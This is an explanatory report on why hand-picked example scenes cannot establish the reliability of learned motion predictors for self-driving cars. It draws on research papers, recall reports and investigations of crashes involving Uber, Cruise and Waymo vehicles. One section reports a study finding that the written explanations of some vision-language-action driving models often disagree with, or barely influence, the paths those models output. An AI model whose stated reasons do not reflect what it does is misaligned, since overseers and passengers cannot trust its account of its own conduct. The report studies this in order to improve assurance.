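# Safety assurance of learned motion prediction in self-driving cars: why chosen examples do not establish reliability

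## What a motion predictor does and what assurance has to show

Motion prediction, in self-driving cars, is the task of estimating where other road users will be over the next few seconds. The predictor is the part of the self-driving system that makes these estimates. The system as a whole is the hardware and software that performs the entire driving task, and laws and standards call it an automated driving system (ADS). The car it controls, the ego vehicle, cannot stop or swerve instantly, so the system has to choose a path before the drivers, cyclists and pedestrians around it have finished what they are doing. Researchers first built predictors from hand-written rules. Neural networks that learn from recorded traffic have since surpassed those rules, and *Long-term Traffic Scene Prediction via Polynomial Representations in Autonomous Driving* (Yao, 2026) describes the learned models as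 dominating the state of the art.

Safety assurance means producing justified confidence that a system is acceptably safe. This is harder for a learned predictor because engineers did not write the rules that turn a scene into a forecast, so they cannot check those rules line by line. Developers often offer as evidence a few scenes in which the forecast looks right. The strength of that evidence depends on what the predictor does and what they are trying to establish about it.

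### One scene through the system

A self-driving car is travelling at 40 km/h along a residential street, and ahead on the right another car is edging out of a driveway.

Amazon Science's undated article *How the Zoox robotaxi predicts everything everywhere all at once* describes a robotaxi built by Amazon's subsidiary Zoox. The vehicle carries cameras, radar, infrared cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Perception software first identifies objects in the sensor readings, and tracking then links detections of the same object over time. Tracking shows, for example, that the car in the driveway was stationary for two seconds and then crept forward at walking pace. The predictor combines this history with a map and outputs possible future paths. The planner, which chooses the ego vehicle's own path, treats those paths as constraints and may hold speed, slow down or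 move over within the lane. Control software converts the chosen path into steering, throttle and braking.

Zoox's predictor looked up to about eight seconds ahead and recomputed its forecast every tenth of a second. *Technically Speaking*, a series of posts by the developer Motional, also gives eight seconds as the standard look-ahead. At 40 km/h, the self-driving car covers almost 90 metres in that time. A new forecast can correct a bad one a tenth of a second later, when a car pulling out of a driveway, for example, will have moved a little further out, but the correction only helps if there is still room to brake.

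### What goes in and what comes out

*SHARP* (Prutsch, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) presents a recent predictor and writes the task as (F, P) = f(A, L). A contains the recent states, such as positions and headings, of all nearby road users. L contains the map, with each lane given as a sequence of points along its centre line. F is a set of K possible future paths, called modes, for one road user, and P gives the probability of each.

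Public datasets set how much history a predictor receives and how far ahead it forecasts. According to Yao's summary, Argoverse 2, a collection of about 250,000 recorded scenes, provides five seconds of history for forecasting the next six, while Waymo's open dataset provides 1.1 seconds for forecasting the next eight. Both sample ten times a second. With six modes, a common choice, an Argoverse 2 forecast for one road user contains 360 positions and six probabilities. For the car in the driveway, the forecast might assign 55% to the driver waiting, 30% to the car turning right in front of the ego vehicle, 10% to it crossing to turn left, and the remaining 5% to variants of these.

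A model designed to output only the most likely path often predicts the average of two possible futures instead, as another post in Motional's *Technically Speaking* explains. If a car might either wait or pull out, the average is a slow crawl into the lane, which matches neither.

Errors in the predictor's inputs also carry through to its predictions. *Uncertainty Matters* (2026) describes a case in which sensor noise causes mapping software to report a sharp bend that does not exist. The predictor then follows the false bend, and its path is "confident yet incorrect". Driveways are a known problem. Prutsch and colleagues publish one failure in which a vehicle turns into a driveway that is missing from the map.

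### Learning from recorded traffic

Training needs no hand labelling. The dataset's makers split each recorded scene at a reference moment, with the part before it as the input and the part after it as the answer. *SHARP*, like much current work, uses what engineers call "winner takes all" training. The network outputs its K paths, and the training procedure finds the one closest to what the road user did. It then adjusts the network to bring that path closer and raise its probability.

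The rule keeps the modes apart, but it has a drawback that matters for assurance. A recording contains only one future per scene. If the driver in the driveway waited, the training step corrects the "waits" path and leaves the shape of the "pulls out" path unchanged. This example cannot show whether the second path was sensible. Only other recordings, in which somebody in a similar position did pull out, can improve it.

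*Motion Forecasting in Continuous Driving* (2024) observes that road users in the recordings mostly do something trivial, such as going straight at nearly constant speed, and links this imbalance to its model's mistakes at turns. In another published failure, the model predicts that a car will drive on, but the car parks at the roadside. Much of the remaining risk comes from the long tail, the very many kinds of situation that are each rare. A large fleet meets such situations constantly. Waymo, whose robotaxis drive millions of miles a week, says in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) that they deal with "one in a million events" weekly. Shao, Xu and colleagues (2023) warn in *Failure Detection for Motion Prediction of Autonomous Driving* that a predictor's performance may degrade seriously in rare or unknown scenes because the training data did not cover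 them.

### Why nobody can write down the right answer

An engineer can specify the distance within which a car's brakes will stop it from a given speed on a dry road. There is no comparable specification for the forecast of what the driveway car will do.

Motion prediction is difficult partly because an automated vehicle has no direct access to other road users' intentions or planned manoeuvres and must infer them from motion, context and traffic rules (Rahmani, Rasouli et al., *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, 2026). Sometimes those cues are absent. Prutsch and colleagues show a vehicle that waits at an intersection and later turns right, with nothing in the observations to indicate it would turn, and another that stops for a reason the perception data do not contain. It is hard to call these defects of the network, because a human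 observer with the same data would also have missed the turn and the stop.

Several futures would remain plausible even if the predictor interpreted every cue correctly. A driver who has crept forward for two seconds may wait or go, and the recording shows only which happened that day. A reasonable requirement is therefore that the predictor give each future its proper probability, not that it output what will happen. Checking whether 30% was the right probability takes many scenes, because a single scene can never confirm it.

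The right forecast also depends on the ego vehicle's own plan, which the planner has not yet made. The driver will probably take the gap if the ego vehicle slows, and wait if it holds its speed. Yao notes that running prediction and planning strictly one after the other produces overly conservative driving, but follows the benchmarks in leaving the ego vehicle's plan out of the predictor's inputs. Zoox's engineers described work on a loop in which the planner can query the predictor for how others would respond to each of several possible actions.

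Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) argue in *What's Really Different with AI?* that much of this difficulty comes from the open world, in which no developer can foresee every situation, and that it affects automated driving however engineers implement it. That seems right for the driveway example, where a hand-coded predictor would be just as unable to read the driver's intentions. According to them, the network adds opacity and the possibility that a slight change in the input produces a large change in the output. Going back to rules would remove the opacity but not the difficulty of the open world.

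### When one network predicts and plans

Perception, prediction and planning are also becoming less separate. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that when the modules are separate, each team optimises its own measure, and the predictor may produce futures that the planner cannot use. Newer designs train the parts together to improve the final driving plan. In *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025), for example, a single decoder plans the ego vehicle's path and predicts how other road users will move, whereas older designs predict first and plan afterwards. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a similar design in a working fleet. The World Decoder, a single component, predicts other road users' behaviour and generates the car's own path, which a separate onboard layer then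 verifies.

Tesla, Wayve and Waabi go further, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), and are developing single networks that take in raw sensor data and output steering commands. Waymo's vice president of onboard software told Axios that pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety bar at its scale. The article notes that Waymo has a commercial interest in that conclusion. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) cites end-to-end methods that skip explicit prediction, but Yao finds that the competitive systems typically keep it as an intermediate task.

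Guan and colleagues distinguish networks that predict other road users only during training from networks that also output the forecast on the road. Once deployed, the first kind outputs only a path for the ego vehicle, so testers have no forecast to examine and can judge only the driving. With the second kind, testers can compare the forecast with what happened next, but a good forecast proves less than it does in a modular system. Guan and colleagues warn that joint training allows shortcuts, in which the network relies too heavily on the ego vehicle's own motion or route and underuses the camera input. The forecast for the driveway car might be excellent even if the plan hardly depends on it. To find out, engineers have to remove or alter parts of the input and check whether the plan changes, and they have to test the resulting driving as a whole.

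Some of the newest systems also accept spoken or written instructions, which create different kinds of hazards. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car that reverses on a passenger's command without adequately assessing the situation.

### Accuracy, reliability and safety

People who call a predictor "good" may mean any of three properties, and evidence for one is often taken as evidence for another.

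Accuracy is how closely the predicted motion matches what road users did in a set of recordings. Researchers usually measure it by displacement error, the distance in metres between a predicted position and the recorded one.

Reliability is a failure rate under stated conditions. Stating it requires a definition of failure, a unit of exposure such as miles or hours, and a description of where and when the rate holds. For a self-driving system, that description is the operational design domain (ODD), which covers the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the developer intends the system to drive. A rate measured on wide, dry suburban streets does not carry over to a snowy city centre.

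Nolte and colleagues take their definition of safety from ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. It defines safety as the "absence of unreasonable risk", where unreasonable means unacceptable by society's valid moral standards. Safety is a property of the whole vehicle in operation, not of the predictor alone. According to Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026), Zoox assesses its driving software together with the vehicle and the people and processes that support the fleet. Zoox (2026) requires its robotaxis to be "significantly safer" than a benchmark based on published data on crashes involving human drivers, adjusted to its ODD. The Next Web (2026) notes that the company does not give its fleet's current figure.

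The driveway example shows that a prediction can be very inaccurate without creating danger. Suppose the ego vehicle has just passed the driveway. In the most probable mode, the other car turns left, away from the ego vehicle, but the driver actually turns right. After four seconds at 5 metres per second, the predicted and actual positions are nearly 40 metres apart. This large error is harmless because neither position is in the ego vehicle's way.

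Now suppose the ego vehicle is still approaching. The forecast puts the other car's bumper half a metre short of the lane when it stops, but the bumper ends up a metre inside. Argoverse 2 would not count this 1.5-metre error as a miss, because it tolerates errors of up to two metres. But an ego vehicle two metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has only 75 centimetres on each side, so it would hit the bumper if its planner relied on the forecast and held its course.

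Other parts of the system may still prevent the crash. According to The Next Web, Zoox's vehicle has a separate collision checker, with its own perception, that can veto the main system's planned path. The consequence of a prediction error thus depends on the planner, the safeguards and the ego vehicle's position, none of which a displacement error measures. Nolte and colleagues relay a call for research to connect the performance measures of AI models with safety measures for the whole system. ISO/PAS 8800, the specification for AI in road vehicles, does not define that connection.

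### What counts as a qualitative case study

In this report, a qualitative case study is one or a few scenes that somebody selected and that people judge by eye to evaluate a predictor. If the same scene were instead drawn at random from a month of driving and scored by a fixed rule, it would be one data point in a sample.

The most common form is a figure in a research paper that shows a street from above, with the predicted paths drawn over the real one. *LaneRCNN* (2021) justifies its pictures by saying that metric numbers "only reveal part of the story", and presents turns, curved roads, interactions and a car driving off the road. *Dynamic Intent Queries for Motion Transformer-based Trajectory Prediction* (2025) says its scenes are there to "showcase the distinct capabilities" of its models. They include an illegal U-turn and a car leaving the road for an unmarked parking lot. Such figures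 don't always flatter the model, and the missing driveway in *SHARP* comes from a figure devoted to failures.

Companies tend to publish videos. Waymo (2026) introduced its simulator with a sequence in which its system evades a vehicle driving the wrong way. The sequence starts from a real event and continues with generated camera and lidar images. In a demonstration drive, the car follows a chosen route on a real road, in front of passengers or a camera. Guan and colleagues list a real-road demonstration as the evaluation evidence for PilotNet, a 2016 network that steered directly from camera images.

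To replay a single incident, engineers reconstruct a real event, often one that went wrong, and run the system through it again, sometimes with changes. According to The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google DeepMind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios*, Waymo's simulator lets engineers test whether its system could have handled a situation differently.

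## What a chosen scene can show and what it cannot

One example is enough to show that a predictor can do something, so qualitative case studies are good evidence of capability. They are nearly worthless as evidence of reliability, because reliability depends on the failure rate, which a picture cannot show.

### What one scene establishes

A single success proves that a behaviour is possible. *Future Dynamic 3D Reconstruction* (2026) presents a model that forecasts how driving scenes develop, including the motion of the car's own cameras. One figure shows its forecast for a scene from nuScenes, a public driving dataset it had not trained on. The car has just begun a left turn, and the model correctly predicts that it will complete the turn smoothly. This shows that the model can predict a turn on unfamiliar data, but not that it usually does, and the paper's next figure gives reason to doubt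 it. In two scenes from Waymo's data, the model mixes forward motion into sideways motion, which the paper attributes to a bias towards driving straight ahead. A reader who saw only the first figure might have concluded that the model handles turns well.

A single failure refutes the claim that a failure never happens, no matter how it was found. In *Autonomous Vehicle Policy Issues*, a presentation to San Francisco's transportation authority, Koopman (2023) recalled a pre-deployment claim that a robotaxi with lidar, cameras and radar "would never rear-end a city bus", which one crash was enough to refute.

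A failure can also suggest its cause. In a scene published by Prutsch and colleagues, the forecast goes straight on past a driveway that is missing from the map, which suggests that correcting the map might fix the error. This is only a hypothesis until engineers add the driveway and run the scene again. If the forecast still goes straight on, the explanation was wrong or incomplete.

Developers can then use the same scene to test every later version of the software. This is useful because a change that improves average performance can bring back an old mistake. But once developers have worked on a scene until the software passes, a pass is weak evidence of how the software will perform at other driveways.

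### Six successes and two predictors

The inference from "these scenes look right" to "the predictor is reliable" depends on four assumptions: the scenes are a fair sample, they cover the conditions in which the car will drive, a viewer can judge safety from a drawn path, and the car will run the same software. The assumption that the sample is fair usually fails first.

Suppose predictor A is wrong in 1 scene in 20 and predictor B in 1 in 10,000. A would be wrong in about 2,200 of the 44,097 scenes in the validation part of Waymo's motion dataset, and B in about four. Both would have more than enough successes to fill a six-picture gallery, so a gallery that shows only successes cannot show which predictor is more reliable.

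Now suppose a program draws six scenes at random and the predictor gets all six right. The probability of this is 0.95^6, or about 0.735, for A and 0.9999^6, or about 0.999, for B. The likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the result is under B than under A, is about 1.36. Someone who began with even odds on whether the pictures came from A or B should now give B a probability of about 58%. The six successes raise that probability only slightly, even though the predictors' error rates differ by a factor of 500. It would take 59 random successes in a row to favour B by 20 to 1.

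A failure in a single scene drawn at random would be far more informative, favouring A over B by 500 to 1. Chosen failures don't provide this evidence, because even B makes about four errors, enough to fill a row of failure pictures. Publishing failures is more open than omitting them and shows readers what can go wrong, but it doesn't show how often.

Two papers from other areas of machine learning show how misleading selected results can be. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018), which describes a large collection of datasets for testing classification methods, makes an idea it calls vacuous look very good by reporting results on twenty chosen datasets. *A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking* (2018) compares two standard algorithms on 66 datasets. One is better on average, but someone who chooses which results to report can make the other look better.

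Authors can choose unrepresentative scenes without being dishonest. They naturally pick scenes that are clear, interesting and easy to draw, and a scene in which the forecast went badly wrong can look like a poor illustration of the method. *The UCR Time Series Archive* points out that an outsider can hardly tell whether authors made their choice before or after they saw the results.

### How recent papers use their pictures

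*UniMotion* (2026) presents one network for simulating traffic, predicting other road users' motion and planning the ego vehicle's path. Its qualitative results section has one figure with four panels, two showing simulated traffic, one showing predictions and one showing planning. The paper gives no rule for choosing these scenes from the 44,097 available. It concludes that they "demonstrate our network's capability in handling multiple motion tasks", which is a fair claim about what the network can do.

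The same paper's benchmark table is much more informative about how often the network succeeds. The miss rate on Waymo's prediction benchmark is 11.6%, so in roughly one case in nine, none of the network's six predicted paths came close enough to the real one. If cases were independent, six randomly chosen cases would include at least one miss slightly more than half the time. The single prediction panel in the main text does not indicate how often the network misses. An appendix does show failures, including a simulated collision in a crowded parking lot and sudden turns that the network failed to predict.

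*SHARP*, by Prutsch and colleagues, shows forecasts at three successive moments beside a rival model's forecast in one figure, and three failures in another. It does not state how the examples in either figure were selected. It says that failures "commonly" come from movements that nobody could have anticipated, often with inadequate map data as a contributing cause. *Streaming Real-Time Trajectory Prediction Using Endpoint-Aware Modeling* (2026) gives the same explanation in almost the same words, also next to a figure of failures. "Commonly" is a claim about frequency, and three pictures cannot support it. A count would have been easy to add. The explanation may well be right, but it is also convenient, since it puts much of the blame on the data and on the unpredictability of drivers.

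*MobileWAM* (2026), a paper on household robots, gives such a count by sorting all the robot's failed attempts by cause. About 40% were errors in locating where to grasp or release an object, 25% were collisions, 20% were failures to recover from a first mistake, and the rest had two less common causes. Because the count includes every failure, a reader who disagrees with the categories still knows that no awkward cases were left out.

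*MotoVerse* (2026), a benchmark built around motorised two-wheelers in dense traffic, also presents its examples better than most papers. For a task in which models name a manoeuvre, it shows the same five clips for all twelve models, ordered by how many models were right. No model correctly identified a U-turn. Only one correctly identified a left turn through dense traffic, and the paper notes that this model tends to answer "left turn" anyway. Shown alone, that clip would have looked like a success in a hard scene. Readers need the model's answers on many other clips to see that it was probably luck.

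### Conditions the scenes leave out

Scenes drawn at random from a dataset can represent only that dataset. Both Argoverse collections come from the United States, for example, so even a random selection from them provides no direct evidence about traffic in Delhi or Naples.

Conditions of use also include how long a road user has been in view. A car that has just come round a corner has been visible for far less than the five seconds of history used in the standard Argoverse 2 test. In *SHARP*, Prutsch and colleagues ran two earlier predictors, RealMotion and DeMo, with less history than in their standard set-up. When the history was cut from five seconds to three, at the same point in the recordings, DeMo's miss rate rose from 13% to 25%. RealMotion's rose from 16% to 23%, and the new model's from 14% to 19%. The paper's comparison figure cannot show this weakness in DeMo, because all of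 DeMo's forecasts in it were made at the standard moment, with five seconds of history.

Listing the kinds of situation that matter and showing at least one scene of each is better than showing a gallery of favourites, and developers increasingly test whole systems on lists of scenarios. But estimating risk also requires knowing how often each situation occurs and how much performance varies within it. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) finds that most statistical work on the safety of automated vehicles concerns miles driven, and that the foundations for reasoning from scenarios remain largely unexplored. Six pictures are an even weaker basis for estimating risk than a systematic catalogue of scenarios.

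### What the eye can judge

People can easily spot some kinds of error in a drawing, such as a predicted path that runs through a building or wobbles in a way no car could. The pictures in *MotoVerse* show two problems that an average error in metres would hide. Averaging several sampled futures can produce a path that matches no plausible motion, and some models predict the wrong direction for a bus that is barely moving.

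Safety is harder to see in a figure, because a dangerous error can look much smaller than a harmless one. If a figure is six centimetres wide and covers 100 metres of street, the driveway car's dangerous 1.5-metre error would be less than a millimetre long, while its harmless 40-metre error would stretch across more than a third of the picture.

A viewer who checks whether the predicted line lies close to the real one is making a rough estimate of displacement error. In *Measuring What Matters*, Da, Isele and colleagues (2025) tested whether smaller errors are associated with better driving. They fed the forecasts of three learned predictors to the same planner in simulated versions of 9,059 nuScenes scenes, and scored the resulting drives for safety, comfort and travel time. Scenes with smaller average errors had somewhat worse drives, with a correlation between low error and the overall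 score of −0.34 to −0.40. Average error had almost no relation to collisions.

Some of that negative correlation may come from the scenes rather than the predictors. In congested traffic, for example, cars barely move, so errors are small and journeys are slow. Even so, the result does not support the idea that a forecast is safe to drive on if it looks close.

Da and colleagues then propose a measure of how widely a predictor's modes spread, and illustrate it with a case study in which two predictors receive the same scene. The predictor whose paths fan out scores 0.346, and the one whose paths stay together scores 0.056. Da and colleagues call this correct, and it is, in the sense that the scores match the spread a reader can see in that one scene. Whether spread helps a planner is a separate question, which they rightly examine using the full set of scenes.

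Viewers can also disagree with each other about the same picture, a problem that belongs with the scoring of predictions.

### The software that will drive the car

The network used to produce a published figure is rarely the exact one that will run in a car carrying passengers. Developers retrain it, shrink it to fit the car's computer or connect it to a different planner. Even an unchanged network can behave differently if the surrounding software runs it in another way.

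In *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction*, Yadav and Meisen (2026) trained a network on recorded driving to predict the ego vehicle's path, then let the simulated car follow that path for six seconds at a busy intersection in Frankfurt. When the network predicted once and the car followed the whole path, 1.43% of runs ended in a collision, compared with 14.04% when the same network made a new prediction every half second. Each new prediction started from a position slightly off the recorded one, the errors built up, and the car drifted into situations unlike those in the training data.

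Updating the prediction every half second led to several times the collision rate of a single prediction, even after a special training procedure reduced the half-second rate to 5.81%. One would expect more frequent updates to help, and Zoox's deployed system makes them even more often. A picture of the path at the starting moment would be identical in both cases, because the network and its input are the same at that point.

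Public demonstrations are limited evidence too, because the company chooses which drive to publish. *Self-Driving Deception* recounts reports by Bloomberg and other outlets that Tesla deliberately misled the public about its cars' ability to drive themselves, and discusses a video the company released in 2016. Even when a company does not intend to mislead, viewers cannot tell from a finished video how many attempts came before it or how the company prepared the route.

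### When the model explains itself

Some newer driving models, called vision-language-action (VLA) models, write a sentence about the scene before they output a path. *Alpamayo-R1* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes an NVIDIA model of the same name that combines "Chain of Causation" reasoning with planning. A typical output might be that the car should stop to yield to a pedestrian in the crosswalk. A published example of this kind is a qualitative case study with a caption written by the model, so it has all the problems above. Relying on it as evidence also requires assuming that the sentence describes why the car moved as it did.

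Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, checked this in several ways. The simplest was to take every scene in which the model's text committed to going left or right and see on which side the model's own path ended:

| Model | Scenes where text and path agreed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 187 of 202 | 93% |
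| Alpamayo-R1 | 59 of 121 | 49% |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 71 of 155 | 46% |

For the two Alpamayo models, the stated direction matched the direction of the path about as often as expected by chance. The test is a little crude, because a car that edges left within its lane on a right-hand bend still ends up to the right. But bends should roughly cancel out over many scenes, and Alpamayo-1.5's "left" and "right" paths ended only a centimetre apart at the median. The AutoVLA figures come from a different dataset, but on the dataset used for the Alpamayo models, AutoVLA's stated direction still matched its path in 66 of 74 scenes.

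But agreement does not show that the text influences the path. To test that, Manalu and colleagues edited the model's sentence, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right", and had the model produce a path from the altered text. They subtracted the effect of a harmless rewording and compared the remainder with the change from blanking the cameras. In Alpamayo-1.5, the most responsive model, the largest effect was 19% of the change from blanking the cameras. In AutoVLA, which had 93% agreement, deleting the text changed the path more than reversing its meaning did. Its text and path probably agree because both derive from the same images, not because one determines the other.

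They also erased from the images the object given as the reason in the model's original explanation. The new explanations consistently no longer included it, which is a good sign, but the new paths did not always match the new explanations.

*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 13 models could identify which things in a scene affect the car's behaviour. For instance, a green light affects the car now, a pedestrian on the kerb would affect it after stepping out, and a van parked at the side has no effect. The best model answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, and four scored below chance. Across models, accuracy on these questions was not statistically related to the accuracy of their paths. According to *Commit2Drive* (2026), earlier audits found that the reasoning of driving models is often ungrounded or only weakly tied to the path.

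Developers are working on the problem, and some measure it. *dVLM-AD* (2025) says its examples show more consistency between reasoning and action than rival models achieve, and supports this with a table of consistency scores. It also notes that consistency is higher on nuScenes, where the right manoeuvre is often to go straight or keep speed. Easy scenes therefore make a model's explanations, as well as its forecasts, look better than they are.

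### Why look at scenes at all

Given all this, one might conclude that papers should drop their pictures and print only numbers. That would be a mistake.

The best reason to keep chosen scenes is that they help engineers diagnose failures. An engineer can see from a miss rate of 11.6% that something is wrong, but not whether to fix the map, the training data or the network. Engineers get the idea that driveways are missing by looking at failures. Numbers can also mislead when the measure is poor, as the results of Da and colleagues suggest, and people often notice a poor measure by looking at scenes where its result makes no sense.

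The argument for studying individual scenes is stronger when failures are rare. Predictor B fails in about four scenes out of 44,097. Four failures are too few for detailed statistics about causes, but an engineer can study each one for a day. If one involves a child running after a ball, it matters more than its small effect on the average suggests. This argument applies to scenes that engineers look for because something went wrong, and it does not justify relying on a selection of successes.

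Informing the public is a weaker but valid reason to use chosen examples. Few passengers can interpret a displacement error, but a short video can show them what the car is supposed to do at a crossing. Yu and colleagues say that written explanations help passengers understand the car and make them feel safer. But an explanation can have this effect even if it doesn't match the car's behaviour, so a company that uses examples to inform people should show the failure rate alongside the examples.

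### Reporting rules that would help

A few inexpensive habits would make published scenes much more useful.

Authors can draw some scenes at random and publish the code and the random seed. Six random scenes are weak evidence, as the example of A and B showed, but they give readers a fair impression of typical behaviour. Authors can put several hundred more in an online appendix.

Researchers can also show the worst cases by a named measure, such as the ten scenes with the largest errors. Predictor A's ten worst scenes would all be failures, while predictor B's would include about four failures and the rest would be correct forecasts. These ten scenes distinguish the two predictors far better than six random successes do. The selection is only as useful as the measure, however, and the scenes with the largest displacement errors may not be the most dangerous.

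A paper that shows chosen scenes should also report how many scenes its authors ran, how many failed by a stated definition, and how many they looked at before choosing. Calling the scenes "real-world" or "representative" does not replace these counts. *Sampling in Software Engineering Research* (2020) examined 120 articles and found arguments for the quality of the sample in 86 of them, often after a questionable or unexplained selection. The most common argument, in 29 articles, was that the material was "real".

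Finally, authors can fix the scenes before they see any results and use the same ones for every model they compare. This matters because readers cannot reliably detect selection afterwards. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) studied a related case, explanations of how a different input would have changed a model's output. It found that cherry-picked explanations can be statistically indistinguishable from ordinary variation, even when the checker has extensive access. Being able to reproduce the stated procedure also didn't prove that anyone had followed it. The paper concludes that rules have to constrain the choice in advance.

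An outside body could hold the list of scenes for testing a driving predictor and release it only after the developer has frozen the software. The body would need to replace the list regularly, since developers will tune their next version to any scene they have seen.

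## Four crashes in which a wrong prediction played a part

In four crashes between 2018 and 2025, investigators or the company involved named a wrong prediction of another road user's motion as a contributing factor. The evidence is strongest for the first, which an independent federal agency investigated for twenty months. The main accounts of the other three are short recall reports that the companies wrote and filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States. These recalls were software updates that the companies made to their own cars.

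### Uber in Tempe, March 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV with Uber's experimental self-driving system struck and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk, and the car had been travelling at about 45 mph (72 km/h). The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data. The timeline below comes from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

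Uber's system classified each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other", then predicted its path from the typical goal of that class and the object's past positions. For example, the goal of a vehicle in a lane was normally to continue along it. Objects classified as "other" had no goal, so the system treated them as stationary. Whenever an object's class changed, the system discarded its past positions.

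| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Standing still and along the left lane, alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
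| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors detected the woman early and kept detecting her. But each time the system changed her class, it discarded the evidence that she was walking and went back to predicting that she would stand still. When it kept the same class long enough to build up some history, at 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, it predicted that she would travel along the lane, as a vehicle or cyclist would. It never classed her as a pedestrian, and its design did not account for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk.

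The car was 74 metres away 3.9 seconds before impact, and could have stopped with a steady deceleration of 2.7 m/s², well under the system's limit of 7 m/s². By 1.2 seconds before impact, it had a little over 20 metres left and would have needed almost 27 to stop, even at the full 7 m/s².

The system then did not brake for one second. Uber had built in this delay, called action suppression, because it was worried that false alarms would cause violent braking. During the delay, the system was supposed to check the hazard or the operator was supposed to take over, but the system did not alert the operator when the delay began. With 0.2 seconds left, it sounded an alert and began a plan to slow down gently, because its design did not allow hard braking just to make a crash less severe. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

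The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road, not the prediction, as the probable cause. She was distracted by a television show she was streaming on her phone, and she looked down about six seconds before the crash and up again about one second before it. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency. The pedestrian's impairment by drugs and Arizona's thin oversight of testing also contributed.

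Uber had also removed safeguards. The previous autumn it had cut the operators in each car from two to one, and its system switched off Volvo's own emergency braking whenever the system was driving. The wrong forecast was one of several failures, most of which had to happen together for the crash to occur.

### Cruise in San Francisco, March 2023

On 23 March 2023, a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, drove into the back of a city bus in San Francisco. The bus was articulated, with two sections joined by a flexible link. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) describes the sequence. The bus pulled out of a stop in front of the car, and the car's sensors could detect both sections at that point. As the bus moved into the lane, its rear section hid the front one. The bus then slowed down.

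The software kept estimating that the hidden front section was moving forward with the traffic. Since the two sections are joined, it predicted that the rear would keep moving too. The rear section was in view and slowing, but the car relied on its estimate for the front section and braked too late.

The mistake was to give the estimate for the hidden section more weight than direct observation of the visible one. Keeping track of things that have gone out of view is still normally a good idea, because losing track of a cyclist behind a van would be dangerous.

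Cruise released the faulty software on 12 January, ten weeks before the crash, and all 300 of its systems had it. An update can therefore introduce a prediction error that earlier versions did not have, and the miles those versions drove are no evidence that the new one is free of it. This was also Cruise's second recall over prediction in under a year. The first followed a crash in June 2022 and concerned left turns without a green arrow, in which the software could "incorrectly predict another vehicle's path", according to Claims Journal's *GM’s Cruise Recalls 80 Self-Driving Cars Due to Risk of Crash* (2022).

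### Waymo in Phoenix, December 2023

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck was pulling a pickup through Phoenix, facing backwards and at an angle. The tow truck drove straight along the central turning lane, while the pickup stuck out into the travel lane on the right. A driverless Waymo car came up behind in that travel lane, and the car's front left corner touched the pickup. The tow truck drove on, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup.

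Both contacts were at low relative speed, nobody was hurt and neither car had passengers. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) attributes the defect to the large steering angle of the pickup's rearmost axle, which kept the pickup from lining up behind the truck. In *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024), Waymo says that a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two vehicles led its cars to predict the pickup's motion incorrectly. It does not publish the path that they predicted. One plausible explanation is that the software expected the pickup to move roughly the way its wheels pointed, as vehicles normally do.

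### The same error in every car

The second collision is more interesting than the first because both Waymos had the same software, as did the rest of the 444 cars in the recall. If a human driver had clipped the pickup, the next driver, with different habits and attention, would very probably have gone round it.

Suppose 1,000 human drivers pass such a pickup, and each independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting it. The average number of collisions is one, and the chance of none is 37%. Now suppose 1,000 cars with identical software pass it. There is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the software mishandles this kind of load, and if it does, every car hits the pickup. The average is still one collision, but there is a 99.9% chance of none and a 0.1% chance of 1,000. Real cars fall between these extremes because they approach in different positions and at different speeds.

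When a thousand cars running the same software pass the same obstacle, this is closer to one test repeated than to a thousand independent tests. A fleet can therefore have a good safety record despite a fault in its software, until it meets a situation that triggers the fault, and then several cars can fail on the same day.

Waymo had a similar problem in 2026, though the fault did not concern the motion of other road users. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists five events on 19 April in which the company's cars drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven of its cars entered freeway lanes with active construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles.

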